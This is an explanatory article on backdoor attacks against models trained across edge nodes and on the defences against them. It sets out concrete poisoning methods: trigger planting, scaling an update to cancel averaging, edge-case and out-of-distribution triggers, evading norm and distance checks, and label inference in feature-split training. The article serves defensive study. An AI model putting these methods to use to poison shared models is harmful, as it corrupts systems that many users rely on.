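# Defending models trained across edge nodes against backdoors

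## How edge nodes train a model together and how a backdoor enters

An edge node is a device or local server, such as a phone, roadside camera, car or factory gateway, that works close to the source of its data. It has far less computation, memory, power and bandwidth than a data centre. Several edge nodes can still train one machine-learning model together without pooling their data, because each node can train on its own data and pass on only the resulting model. When a server coordinates this in rounds, it is called federated learning.

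Nobody outside a node sees what data it trains on or how it trains. An attacker who controls a node (a "compromised node") can therefore alter its data, its training or the model it sends, and the alteration affects the shared model that everyone uses. One such alteration is a backdoor, which makes the model give an answer the attacker chose whenever a hidden pattern is present, while it works as before on ordinary inputs. Defending against backdoors means keeping them out of the shared model or finding them once they are in it.

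### One round of training

Google researchers introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). They had in mind phones, which hold private text and photographs, often go offline, and upload at 1 MB/s or less. They expected a phone to take part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, and only in a few rounds a day.

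At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random fraction of the nodes and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers, the parameters $w_t$. Each selected node $k$ trains this model on its own $n_k$ examples, often in several passes, and arrives at new parameters $w_{t+1}^{k}$. It sends them back. The server then combines what it receives into one model, a step known as aggregation, by taking a weighted average:

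$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

The sum runs over the nodes in the round, and $n$ is the total number of examples they hold. A node with 600 examples has three times the weight of a node with 200. The server usually has only the node's own report of $n_k$, so a compromised node may be able to raise its weight by overstating that number.

Many systems send the difference from the starting model instead of the full parameters. Since the weights sum to one, the result is the same:

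$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl(w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t\bigr)$$

The word "update" can mean either the model a node has trained or the difference between that model and the one the node received. The difference is more useful to a defender because it isolates what the node contributed.

Whether averaging the parameters of neural networks produces a good model can depend on the parameters they started from. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images. When the two started from different random parameters, their average was a bad model, but when they started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either recogniser. The server therefore sends out a full copy of the current model every round, and compromised nodes receive it too.

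### Three layouts

In the simplest layout, a single server communicates with all the nodes. A cloud server can reach millions of them, but over slow and unpredictable links. An edge server, such as one at a base station, has fast links but can reach only the nodes within range, so the model performs worse because it has too little training data.

*Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combines edge servers with a cloud server. Each node takes $\kappa_1$ training steps, then its edge server averages its nodes' models and sends the result back to them. After $\kappa_2$ such averages, the cloud server averages the edge servers' models. Both kinds of average are weighted by number of examples. With $\kappa_1 = 10$ and $\kappa_2 = 6$, the edge servers communicate with the cloud once every 60 steps. In the paper's experiments, this reduced both training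 time and the end devices' energy use compared with a cloud server alone.

The tiers may also run different models. *Beyond Model Scale Limits* (2025) places larger models on edge and cloud servers than on the end devices, which have the least computing power. The averaging formula then no longer applies directly, because models of different sizes have no matching parameters to average.

Peer-to-peer training does away with the server. Each node has links to some of the others, its neighbours, and exchanges models with them directly. Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences for this layout, write the round in two steps. Node $i$ trains its own model to get $w_i$, then mixes it with what its neighbours send:

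$$w_i^{\text{new}} = a\, w_i + (1-a)\,\mathrm{AGG}\bigl(\{w_j : j \text{ is a neighbour of } i\}\bigr)$$

AGG stands for whatever aggregation rule the node uses, and $a$ is the weight the node gives to its own model. The default network has 20 nodes with 10 neighbours each, and $a$ is 0.5. One intended application is a group of connected cars that learn to recognise traffic signs from their own cameras. Every node ends the round with its own model instead of a single shared one, so one car's model may have a backdoor that another's doesn't.

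### What makes a backdoor a backdoor

One of the earliest demonstrations of a backdoor also used traffic signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector to sort American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added copies of stop-sign images with a small yellow square on the sign and labelled them as speed limits. The model classified 89.3% of ordinary signs correctly, averaged over the three classes, against 90.0% for a model trained without the altered copies. It classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

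The yellow square is the trigger: the pattern or property of an input that activates the backdoor. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, state the attacker's aim as two conditions on a model $f$. For an ordinary input $x$ with true class $y$, a trigger $\tau$ and a target class $t$ that the attacker has picked,

$$\Pr[f(x) = y] \approx 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[f(x \oplus \tau) = t] \approx 1,$$

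where $x \oplus \tau$ is the input with the trigger applied. Clean accuracy measures the first condition: the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate measures the second: the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. In practice the attacker doesn't need a clean accuracy near 100%. It only has to be close enough to an honest model's for nobody to ask questions.

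In the traffic-sign case, average accuracy hid changes for particular types of sign. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0% to 93.3%. A careful tester might have noticed these changes, but could not have told from them that the trigger was a yellow square. A second backdoored model, with a flower as its trigger, averaged 90.2%, slightly better than the model without a backdoor.

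Attack success rates depend on how they are measured. If the test includes images that already belong to the target class, an honest model scores above zero, at about 10% with ten equally common classes. In peer-to-peer training, each node has its own model, so the rate can differ between nodes. Bouchiha and colleagues report the highest rate among the honest nodes, while Biswas and colleagues report an average, and the highest can never be lower than the average.

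A trigger can be a feature already present in the input, so the attacker need not add a sticker or anything else. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, made an image classifier label green cars as birds without altering the photographs. A defence that looks for small patches of odd pixels would miss such a trigger.

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, distinguishes backdoors from two other attacks that are easily confused with them. Conventional data poisoning aims to make the model worse in general, so an ordinary accuracy test exposes it, but such a test cannot expose a backdoor. Adversarial examples leave training alone. The attacker takes a finished model, which may have no backdoor, and computes a small change that pushes an input across a boundary between classes.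 A backdoor moves the boundary during training, so the attacker can choose the trigger freely and later use it without any computation.

A universal adversarial patch falls in between. It is a single pattern that fools a model with no backdoor on many different inputs. The attacker has to derive the patch from the model and cannot choose what it looks like, and it usually succeeds less often than a planted trigger. Because such patches exist, a defender who searches a model for trigger-like patterns may find one that nobody planted.

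### Uneven data

Nodes rarely hold similar data. A phone holds one person's photographs, and a roadside camera records one junction. The research term for such data is non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), but "uneven" is enough here. The counts below are an invented example of three nodes with 300 sign images each.

| Node | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
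| A | 270 | 20 | 10 | 300 |
| B | 15 | 240 | 45 | 300 |
| C | 15 | 40 | 245 | 300 |
| All three | 300 | 300 | 300 | 900 |

The classes balance perfectly across all the nodes together, but no single node's data shows this. Nine tenths of node A's images are stop signs, so its honest training pushes the model towards answering "stop". An honest node with unusual data can look much like a compromised one from outside, and Biswas and colleagues point out that a neighbour may mistake node A's influence for a backdoor with "stop" as its target class.

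To study this, researchers deal out a standard dataset unevenly on purpose. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw each node's class shares $q$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of shares that sum to one:

$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha\, p)$$

The vector $p$ is the overall mix of classes, and the concentration parameter $\alpha$ sets how much each node's mix differs from it. With a very large $\alpha$, every node has the mix $p$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each node ends up with a single class. In one experiment, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, were divided among 100 nodes with 500 images each. Accuracy fell as the data became more uneven, even though every node was honest. In one setting with five nodes per round, the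 accuracy of plain federated averaging dropped to around 35%, while a variant whose server carries over part of the previous rounds' change stayed above 75%.

The meaning of $\alpha$ depends on the formula. In the 2019 definition the entries of $p$ sum to one, so the classes share $\alpha$ among them. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives each class the full $\alpha$. With ten equally common classes, 0.5 in the later paper equals 5 in the earlier one. The two distributions imply that, at 0.5, two images drawn at random from the same node belong to the same class 70% of the time on average under the 2019 definition and 25% of the time under the 2026 one. With perfectly even data the figure would be 10%. The 2026 paper calls its setting severe. Anyone comparing two defences "tested at 0.5" should first check that their data were split the same way.

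Some defences fail much more often when the nodes' data is uneven. Bouchiha and colleagues tested M-Krum, which keeps the updates that lie closest to one another, on traffic signs with 15% of the nodes compromised. Under the Neurotoxin attack, the highest attack success rate at any honest node was 6.0% on even data and 77.3% on uneven data. For FLAME, another defence in the same test, the rate fell from 10.6% on even data to 6.4% on uneven data. Tests on even data alone are therefore weak evidence of how a defence will perform among real nodes.

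### Why averaging is no protection

Averaging largely dilutes a backdoor if the malicious node's update is of ordinary size. When 50 nodes have equally many examples, each node's update gets a fiftieth of the weight. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that averaging cancels most of the contribution of a node that merely trains on triggered images, and that the rest soon fades from the shared model. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (2022) gives the same explanation for why such an update fails.

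The weakness is that nothing in the formula limits how large an update may be. Suppose the current model is $w$ and the attacker wants the next one to be $X$, a model with a backdoor. The compromised node multiplies its change by 50 and sends $w + 50(X - w)$. Write $d_k$ for the changes that the 49 honest nodes make. The server computes

$$w + \frac{1}{50}\cdot 50\,(X - w) + \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{49} d_k \;=\; X + \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{49} d_k .$$

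When the server averages updates from fifty nodes, an attacker can multiply its update by fifty to cancel the division, so the backdoor enters at full strength. Suppose a parameter stands at 0.40, the attacker wants it at 0.90, and the other nodes report no change. If the attacker submits a change of 0.50, the average moves by only 0.01, to 0.41. If it submits a change of 25, the average moves to 0.90.

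That leaves the last term, the honest nodes' own changes to the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that late in training these changes nearly cancel one another, so the new model is almost exactly $X$. Early in training they don't cancel, and the new model is a somewhat distorted version of the attacker's.

The enlargement the attacker needs is one divided by its node's weight, so it depends on the layout. In a peer-to-peer network where each node gives half the weight to its own model and splits the rest equally among 10 neighbours, each neighbour has a weight of 0.05, so an attacker needs a factor of 20 to take over that node's model. On a ring with the same half weight, each node has two neighbours with a weight of 0.25 each, so the factor is 4. If 50 nodes are split equally among five edge servers, a factor of 10 takes over one edge server's model, although averaging at the cloud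 server would dilute the effect to a fifth. Until the cloud server next averages, the nine honest nodes under that edge server train from the attacker's model.

Small networks are vulnerable to backdoors because each node has a large influence on training. Biswas and colleagues measured an average attack success rate above 60% at the honest nodes when one of 16 nodes was compromised in peer-to-peer training on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data.

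An update enlarged fiftyfold is easy to spot, and norm clipping, which scales down any update whose length exceeds a set limit, removes most of its effect. But the server has to see the update to spot it or clip it. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, hides even an update this crude.

### What central defences take for granted

Defences against backdoors existed before anyone applied them to federated learning. Gao and colleagues describe methods that inspect the training data or the finished model, monitor a model in use, or remove a backdoor with or without first checking for one. Most were built for a model trained in one place, and they depend on conditions that an edge system may not provide.

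The most obvious thing a defender loses is access to the training data. When training is centralized, a defender can search the data for mislabelled or odd examples and delete them. That isn't possible here, because all three layouts were designed to keep the data on the nodes.

The defender of a centrally trained model can also often rely on one trusted trainer, whose code and settings can be inspected, whereas at the edge every node trains the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the compromised node and can change its data, its learning rate, the number of training passes, and the parameters just before the node sends them. With one server, or with edge servers below a cloud server, the aggregation step may still be trustworthy. In peer-to-peer training, each node can be sure only of the aggregation it does itself.

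A cloud server has plenty of computing power, an edge server has less, and a sensor has very little. A central defender can spend hours checking one finished model, but a node that checks its neighbours' models in a peer-to-peer network has a new batch to examine every round, using the same hardware that does the training. In the default network of Bouchiha and colleagues, each batch contains ten models.

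Some defences also measure every update against a trusted "root dataset", a clean test set that represents all the data the model will be used on. A server's operator may have collected one, but Bouchiha and colleagues left these defences out of their benchmark because nodes in peer-to-peer training can't be assumed to have such a dataset. A node does have its own data, but this may include few examples of some classes. Node A in the table above could test a model on 270 stop signs but only 10 warnings, so a single misread warning would change its measured accuracy on warnings by ten percentage points.

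## What each participant can and cannot see

A defence can only use information that reaches the party running it. For example, a server that never receives updates separately cannot use a rule that compares them. The first step in choosing a defence is therefore to work out what each participant can see. In the table, an "ordinary node" trains under a server and a "peer" trains without one.

| Participant | Others' data | Others' training | Individual updates | The aggregate | Past behaviour | True identity |
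|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary node | No | No | Only its own | Yes, as the next model it receives | No | No |
| Edge server | No | No | Those of its own nodes, unless secure aggregation hides them | Yes, its own and the cloud server's | Of its own nodes, while they stay in range | Only an account or key |
| Cloud server | No | No | Those of nodes that report to it directly, unless secure aggregation hides them; otherwise one average per edge server | Yes | Of accounts, with long gaps | Only an account or key |
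| Peer | No | No | Its neighbours' | Only the mix it makes itself | Of its neighbours, while the links last | Only an address or key |

An ordinary node sees the least. It can compare the models it receives in two rounds to work out how the shared model changed, but not which nodes changed it. However, it has real data to test the model on, which a server often lacks.

An edge server can examine each of its nodes' updates, but the cloud server above it receives only their average, so any screening of individual updates has to happen at the edge servers. If 50 nodes are split equally among five edge servers, the cloud server receives five averaged models. It can reject one that looks odd, but that also discards the updates from up to nine honest nodes.

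A peer receives its neighbours' models in full and nothing from anyone else. Biswas and colleagues designed their detection method for a node with this limited view. In a network of 20 nodes with 10 neighbours each, a peer cannot see the models of nine other nodes, yet a backdoor from one of them can still reach it through a shared neighbour. The peer can compare the models it receives with its own, but its own may already contain the backdoor.

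Identity is a weak point for every participant. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), a secure aggregation protocol, assumes that nodes sign messages with keys from a public key infrastructure, which ties each key to a registered participant. A signature proves which key signed a message, but not that the device is free of malware or that two keys belong to different people. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) assumes that an attacker can take over existing nodes or add fake ones. Many defences need a majority of honest nodes, and there is little reason to expect one if anyone can easily register a thousand accounts.

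### What secure aggregation hides

A node's update can reveal something about its data, so secure aggregation keeps the server from seeing any individual update. In a simple version, each pair of nodes agrees on a random number that the server doesn't know. One node adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. For example, three nodes with updates of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0 might send 3.1, −0.8 and 1.0. The server can't work out the individual updates from these numbers, but the random parts cancel when it adds them, so it still gets the correct sum of 3.3.

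Three updates of 1.1 also add up to 3.3, and with other random numbers the nodes could send the same three messages, so the server can't tell the two cases apart. The average is 1.1 in both cases, so the next model is the same. If the server could see the individual updates, it could discard the 3.0 and average the other two, which gives 0.15. With only the sum, it must accept 1.1 or discard the whole round.

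Secure aggregation hides each participant's update from the server, which disables every defence that ranks, compares or groups individual updates, including M-Krum and FLAME in their usual forms. *ByzSFL* (2025) points out that it also makes norm clipping harder. The server can still test the combined model, because secure aggregation does not hide it.

Secure aggregation also does not protect the nodes from a dishonest server. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) notes that the server can silently leave out or alter updates. It proposes that a node plant a harmless backdoor of its own and check that it appears in the combined model. Later training erases the backdoor. The paper reports that on ResNet-18, an image classifier, this method is over 1,000 times faster than cryptographic proofs. A defence that strips backdoors from updates might also strip these harmless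 ones, so anyone who wants both the defence and the check would have to test them together.

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a server that plants the backdoor itself. In its experiments on the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, the server could extract information about the nodes' data from the combined updates alone. The server could then alter the final model, which standard secure aggregation does not prevent.

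### How current systems handle the conflict

Google's keyboard app, Gboard, is one of the best-known uses of federated learning. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes its old and new designs. In the old design, phones computed updates, and secure aggregation and added noise limited what those updates revealed to the server. In the new one, phones encrypt their training data and upload it to Google's servers, where training happens inside trusted execution environments. These are hardware-protected areas that shield a program from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders which program is running.

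Before a phone uploads anything, it checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to process the data. A key service running inside protected hardware gives the decryption key only to those programs. The programs add noise to their results, and the operator sees these noisy results but never the data.

For backdoors, the main change is that a compromised phone no longer trains the model, so it can't send an update enlarged fiftyfold, though it can still upload false examples. The program could examine each phone's contribution before using it, since the protected hardware would hide the contents from the operator, but Daly and colleagues describe no check for poisoned data. They had used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters. They also acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security limitations.

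Other protocols leave training on the nodes and try to restore some inspection:

- **Limits on hidden updates.** In Armadillo, nodes encrypt their updates, and the server adds up the encrypted versions and obtains a key that opens only the sum. Each node can attach a proof that its hidden update is within a size limit. The protocol needs three exchanges between server and nodes, against 9 to 13 for an earlier protocol with 1,000 nodes. Its tested settings assume that at most 5% of nodes are compromised. A compromised node can still send any update it likes within the limit.
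- **Checks on concealed values.** *SLVR* (2025) uses secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result from data that none of them can read. It compares each update's length with a multiple of the median length. It also measures how the update changes accuracy on other nodes' validation data.
- **Checks on small groups.** *SMTFL* (2025) combines the updates of three nodes, measures the effect on the shared model and gives all three the same score. An honest node can get a bad score because of its company, so the protocol can put the three into different groups later.

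*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes two similar approaches. PEAR weights encrypted updates by how similar they are, while FedGT tests groups of nodes to find compromised ones.

These protocols restore only part of the visibility that secure aggregation removes. The accuracy check in SLVR and the group score in SMTFL measure the model's performance, which a careful backdoor leaves nearly unchanged. Multiparty computation also needs parties that won't collude. Ma and colleagues say that it is rarely realistic for one organisation to isolate its own servers from each other, and that setting up servers elsewhere adds engineering work and risk.

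### How often a compromised node takes part

A server usually selects only some of the nodes in each round, so compromised nodes come and go. Suppose 10 of 1,000 nodes are compromised and the server picks 50 at random. The probability that at least one of the ten is among them is

$$1 - \binom{990}{50}\Big/\binom{1000}{50} \approx 0.40.$$

About 40% of rounds include at least one compromised node, and about 9% include two or more. Over ten rounds, the chance that at least one compromised node takes part exceeds 99%. About 60% of rounds include only honest nodes, so a defence that always excludes a node will exclude honest nodes in most rounds.

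Each node takes part once in 20 rounds on average. After 100 rounds, the server has received five updates from a typical node, each based on a different version of the shared model. This gives it little basis for judging whether a new update from that node is unusual. An attacker can also sometimes send honest updates to improve its record.

Defenses in real systems can have even less information about each phone. In Google's old system, 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed to a Japanese language model over 3,000 rounds. With 6,500 phones per round, each contributing phone took part about 2.3 times on average. When an English model was trained, no phone could take part more than eight times in 5,000 rounds, and its turns were at least 561 rounds apart. Phones that were available more often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to be selected, so an attacker could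 improve its phones' chances by keeping them plugged in and connected.

Under secure aggregation, the record shows only which nodes took part in each round. If the server knows that particular rounds went wrong, it can still narrow the search by finding the nodes that took part in all of them. If one compromised node among the 1,000 spoiled two rounds, on average only 2.4 honest nodes will also have been in both, and a third bad round brings this down to about 0.1. The method is much weaker with ten compromised nodes, because different nodes may have spoiled different rounds. It also requires the server to notice that a round went wrong, which is the hard part with a backdoor.

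A peer that exchanges models with the same neighbours every round has a much fuller record, though only of those neighbours.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

A defender who holds the finished model can test it for as long as they like, but only on inputs they have or think to construct. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) built backdoors for inputs that are natural but rarely appear in training or test data. They collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, labelled them "truck" and mixed them with a compromised node's ordinary images, making the airline's livery the trigger. The training data, CIFAR-10, has a class for aeroplanes but no Southwest planes, so a test on held-out CIFAR-10 images would miss the backdoor.

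A set of labelled inputs is a $p$-edge-case set if every input in it has probability at most $p$ under the normal data distribution, for some small $p > 0$. An attacker can find such inputs by fitting a probability model to a network's internal outputs on ordinary data and keeping the candidates to which the model assigns low probability.

The experiment used 200 nodes with uneven data. Ten nodes took part in each round, and the attacker took part once every ten rounds. In the simplest attack, the compromised node changed only its data and trained normally. Norm clipping slowed this attack but didn't stop it. Krum, which accepts only the update closest to the others, blocked it, as did Multi-Krum. In a stronger version, the node repeatedly pulled its model back to within a chosen distance of the shared model during training. With that distance tuned, the attack got past all five defences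 tested. Krum made the attack stronger in some rounds, because it could select the attacker's update and discard every update from the honest nodes.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors fade when a node merely trains on altered data. Backdoors that target rare inputs last longer because honest nodes have few examples that would correct them. When Wang and colleagues gave honest nodes half of the plane images with the right labels, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong. It weakened further when honest nodes had 90% of the images.

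Screening can remove this correction. When the Southwest images were divided among the attacker and ten honest nodes, Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted updates from the honest nodes, but only when several of those nodes appeared in the same round. In another test, an honest node had 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected this node, and the shared model then performed poorly on WOW planes.

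### What the hardness results show

Wang and colleagues also proved three results about how hard backdoors are to prevent or detect. These results are often a useful warning against promises of perfect inspection, but they depend on their assumptions.

Their theorem connects backdoors with adversarial examples. Suppose changes of size less than $\varepsilon$ to a set of inputs $D_{\text{edge}}$ make a network give the attacker's answers. Then there is a change to the weights $W_l$ of one layer that produces those answers on the original, unaltered inputs, keeps the answers on a given set of ordinary examples, and satisfies

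$$\lVert W_l - W_l' \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}.$$

Here $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of backdoor inputs, and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's incoming values for all the examples. $\rho$ is small when some examples' values are nearly linear combinations of others'. The new weights in the proof make the layer produce the same output for each backdoor input as it originally did for that input's adversarial version. The later layers then behave as they would on the adversarial version. Guaranteeing that no such weight change exists would therefore also require ruling out the adversarial examples, which nobody knew how to do in general.

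The theorem applies to fully connected networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, and with weight matrices of norm at most one. It also requires the incoming values for all examples to be linearly independent. This is a demanding condition, because with 50,000 training images the layer must receive at least 50,000 numbers per image. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that a compromised node can get the server's average to reach them.

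The second result assumes the defender has a function $g$ that returns the right answer for every input. Even with $g$, deciding whether a ReLU network $f$ differs from it anywhere is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere unless some assignment makes the formula true, so finding an input with a non-zero output amounts to solving the formula. But this result concerns the worst case, and it counts any difference from $g$ as a backdoor. Every real classifier makes some mistakes that aren't caused by a backdoor, so a defender needs to answer a narrower question than whether $f$ and $g$ differ.

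The third result concerns searches that follow gradients, the directions in which small input changes alter the output most. Wang and colleagues construct two small networks that agree except where the average of the $n$ input values exceeds a threshold. Outside that region both outputs and both gradients are zero, so a search that starts there has no gradient to follow. The preprint's proof mistakenly sets the threshold at 1/2, which the average of uniformly random inputs exceeds half the time. A threshold of 3/4 fixes the proof, because the probability of exceeding it is at most $e^{-n/8}$. For an image of 784 pixels, that is less than one in $10^{42}$.

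This last construction assumes that inputs are uniformly random, unlike photographs, and that the defender does not read the weights. In networks this small, reading the weights would reveal the difference.

The three results don't rule out every defence. A defender could still try limiting a node's influence during training, or comparing updates before the server combines them. A defender could also try to find common kinds of backdoor, such as a small patch that sends almost any image to one class, or to weaken a backdoor without first finding it. Wang and colleagues leave open whether some defence can stop their attack.

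### Triggers from outside the task

The 2020 definition excludes inputs with probability zero because, as Wang and colleagues note, these are easier to detect, but Xu and colleagues built an attack from such inputs. Their compromised nodes take images unrelated to the task, such as house numbers in a traffic-sign system, and give them all the same traffic-sign label. The unrelated image is the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to alter a sign.

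A model trained on such images normally stands out from the others. To hide the difference, a compromised node using a version of the attack called SoDa first trains an honest model on its own clean data. It then trains a second model on the altered data, with a penalty for differing from the honest one in distance or direction. In a test with 20 nodes, four of them compromised, SoDa used handwritten digits as triggers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Under plain averaging, the attack success rate was 99.03%, and clean accuracy was 91.80%, against 91.93% without an attack. The success rate also exceeded 99% under seven of eight existing defences. Under the eighth, RFA, which replaces the average with a kind of median, it was still 66.92%.

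BNGuard, a proposed defence, looks for the trace that unrelated training images leave in a model's batch normalisation layers. Many image networks contain these layers, which keep a running mean and variance of the values passing through them, and unrelated images shift these statistics. BNGuard summarises the first such layer of each submitted model in four numbers, sorts the models into two clusters and keeps the larger cluster. On traffic signs with house numbers as triggers, the attack success rate was 5.11% with BNGuard, against 93.91% with M-Krum and 96.48% with FLAME. In a test with 100 nodes, 20 selected per round and uneven CIFAR-10 data, it was 9.82% with BNGuard and more than 99.9% with the other two.

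These are strong results against this attack. Xu and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of malicious updates the defence accepts, so the figure does not measure how often it rejects honest nodes. BNGuard needs batch normalisation and access to individual models, which secure aggregation prevents. It also always produces two clusters and drops the smaller, even in a round with no compromised node. The attackers in the tests knew nothing about the defence. An attacker who knew about it could try to imitate the running means and variances of honest models, as SoDa already imitates their distance and direction.

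### When the parties hold different features

So far each node has had complete examples of its own, but organisations can also train together when they hold different information about the same people. *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (Liu, Yi and Chen, 2020) gives the example of a bank that improves its credit-risk model with an online shop's data on the customers they share, where only the bank has the labels.

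Each party runs its own part of the model on its own features and sends the output to the party with the labels, here the bank. The bank combines the outputs, measures the error and sends back a gradient, which the others use to update their parts. The shop sees neither the labels nor the bank's features or model. The bank sees the shop's outputs but not its data or model. The bank can't screen updates by comparing them, because each party's part of the model does something different. Averaging doesn't dilute an attack by the shop either, since the shop contributes to the prediction for every record.

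The shop can plant a backdoor even though it has no labels. In the simplest design, the gradient it receives for each class is the predicted probability, with one subtracted for the correct class. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is correct, the shop receives 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, and can identify the label from the negative number. For records with its trigger, the shop can then train its part of the model with the gradient it would have received if a class of its choice were correct.

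The bank can prevent this direct reading by adding trainable layers of its own after combining the outputs. But an attacker who knows just one record of the target class can save that record's gradient, scale it up, and use it for the triggered records. During training, the attacker also sends random outputs for the triggered records, so that the bank's layers can't learn to associate the real outputs with the correct label. The attacker sends the real outputs when the model is in use.

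Liu and colleagues tested this on images paired with text, where one party had 634 image features and the attacker had 1,000 text features. The trigger, a particular text feature, occurred in only 152 of 60,000 training records. The bank's extra layers did not stop the backdoor, although the same defence did stop it on handwritten digits split into top and bottom halves. Adding enough noise to the gradients weakened the backdoor but also reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. Sending only the larger gradient values and saving the rest for later rounds weakened it without reducing accuracy. Extra layers combined with sparser gradients are therefore a reasonable starting point, but the evidence is one early study with small models and two datasets.

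## What a node can afford: computation, bandwidth and clean data

A defence that takes hours can't run on a node with a few minutes to spare between rounds, however good its published results are. Before comparing methods, a defender should therefore set a budget that covers the time left in a round after training and communication, the memory left while the node trains, the speed of the link, the number of clean labelled examples of each class and, for a battery-powered node, energy.

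### Counting the passes

A forward pass computes a model's output for one input. A backward pass then works out how that output would change if the input or the parameters changed. Training needs both for every example, and so does trigger inversion, which searches for a small input change that sends many inputs to one class. The number of forward-and-backward passes in such a check is

$$\text{passes} = U \times C \times S \times N,$$

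where $U$ is the number of updates received, $C$ the number of classes tested, $S$ the number of search steps for each class, and $N$ the number of samples in each step.

Suppose a node receives updates from three neighbours and tests each update for ten classes, with 100 steps per class and ten samples per step. The check takes 3 × 10 × 100 × 10 = 30,000 passes. One local epoch, which trains once on each of the node's 5,000 samples, takes 5,000 passes. The check is therefore six times as much work as the training, and with ten neighbours it would be twenty times as much.

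Ten samples per step is modest. According to *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), Neural Cleanse, an early trigger inversion method, needs $2(K-1)n$ backward passes per step, where $K$ is the number of classes and $n$ the number of clean images per class. With ten classes and ten images of each, that is 180 passes per step, which raises the total for checking three updates to 540,000. If $n$ stays the same, the total number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of classes. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites a time of more than eight days for Neural Cleanse on a model with 250 classes.

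A node can save work by testing only its own combined model, which reduces $U$ to one. But by then the backdoor may already be in that model, and the test doesn't identify the neighbour that sent it. The node can instead check one neighbour per round, but with ten neighbours, a compromised one might go unchecked for nine rounds.

### Times and energy on real boards

*Q-LocalAdam* (Waykole and Lone, 2026) measured training on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, using only its CPU. One training step of a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters took 596 ms on eight images, each 32 pixels square. The optimizer, which updates the parameters after each backward pass, took 175 ms of this. Trigger inversion doesn't update the parameters, so a step takes closer to the remaining 421 ms, or about 53 ms per image.

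The Jetson Orin Nano is a faster board with a small GPU. *DART* (Bekdache and Shanbhag, 2025) reports that training a ResNet-18 on it with images of the same size took 0.39 seconds and used 1.43 joules per batch of 64. Both sets of measurements are for training, so the check times below are estimates.

| Work in one round | Passes | Raspberry Pi 5 | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| One local epoch | 5,000 | 6 min | 31 s, 110 J |
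| Check of 3 updates | 30,000 | 26 min | 3 min, 670 J |
| Check of 10 updates | 100,000 | 88 min | 10 min, 2,200 J |

The Jetson estimates assume that the node fills its batches of 64 by testing several classes at once. With batches of ten images, the GPU would probably take longer.

Counting operations gives only a first estimate of training time. Bekdache and Shanbhag also measured training methods that make a model robust to blur, noise and bad weather. Two of them, FedAugMix and FedPrime, need three times as many arithmetic operations as plain federated averaging. FedAugMix took 2.64 times as long, but FedPrime took 21.46 times as long. Neither is a backdoor defence, but a defence that changes local training could also take much longer than its operation count suggests, so a defender should time it on the actual device.

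Speed also depends heavily on the hardware. In *FedX* (2025), which gives nodes smaller or larger parts of a model to train, an older Jetson Nano's GPU was 3 to 31 times faster than its CPU at comparable power. Peak memory ranged from 65 MB to 2,140 MB, depending on the data and the size of the part.

A node may sit idle for part of each training round. *RELIEF* (2026) trained on two Jetson Orin boards, one running at 60 W and the other at 15 W, and recorded how long the faster one waited for the slower one in each round. A fast node could run its checks during this wait without lengthening the round, though the checks would still use energy.

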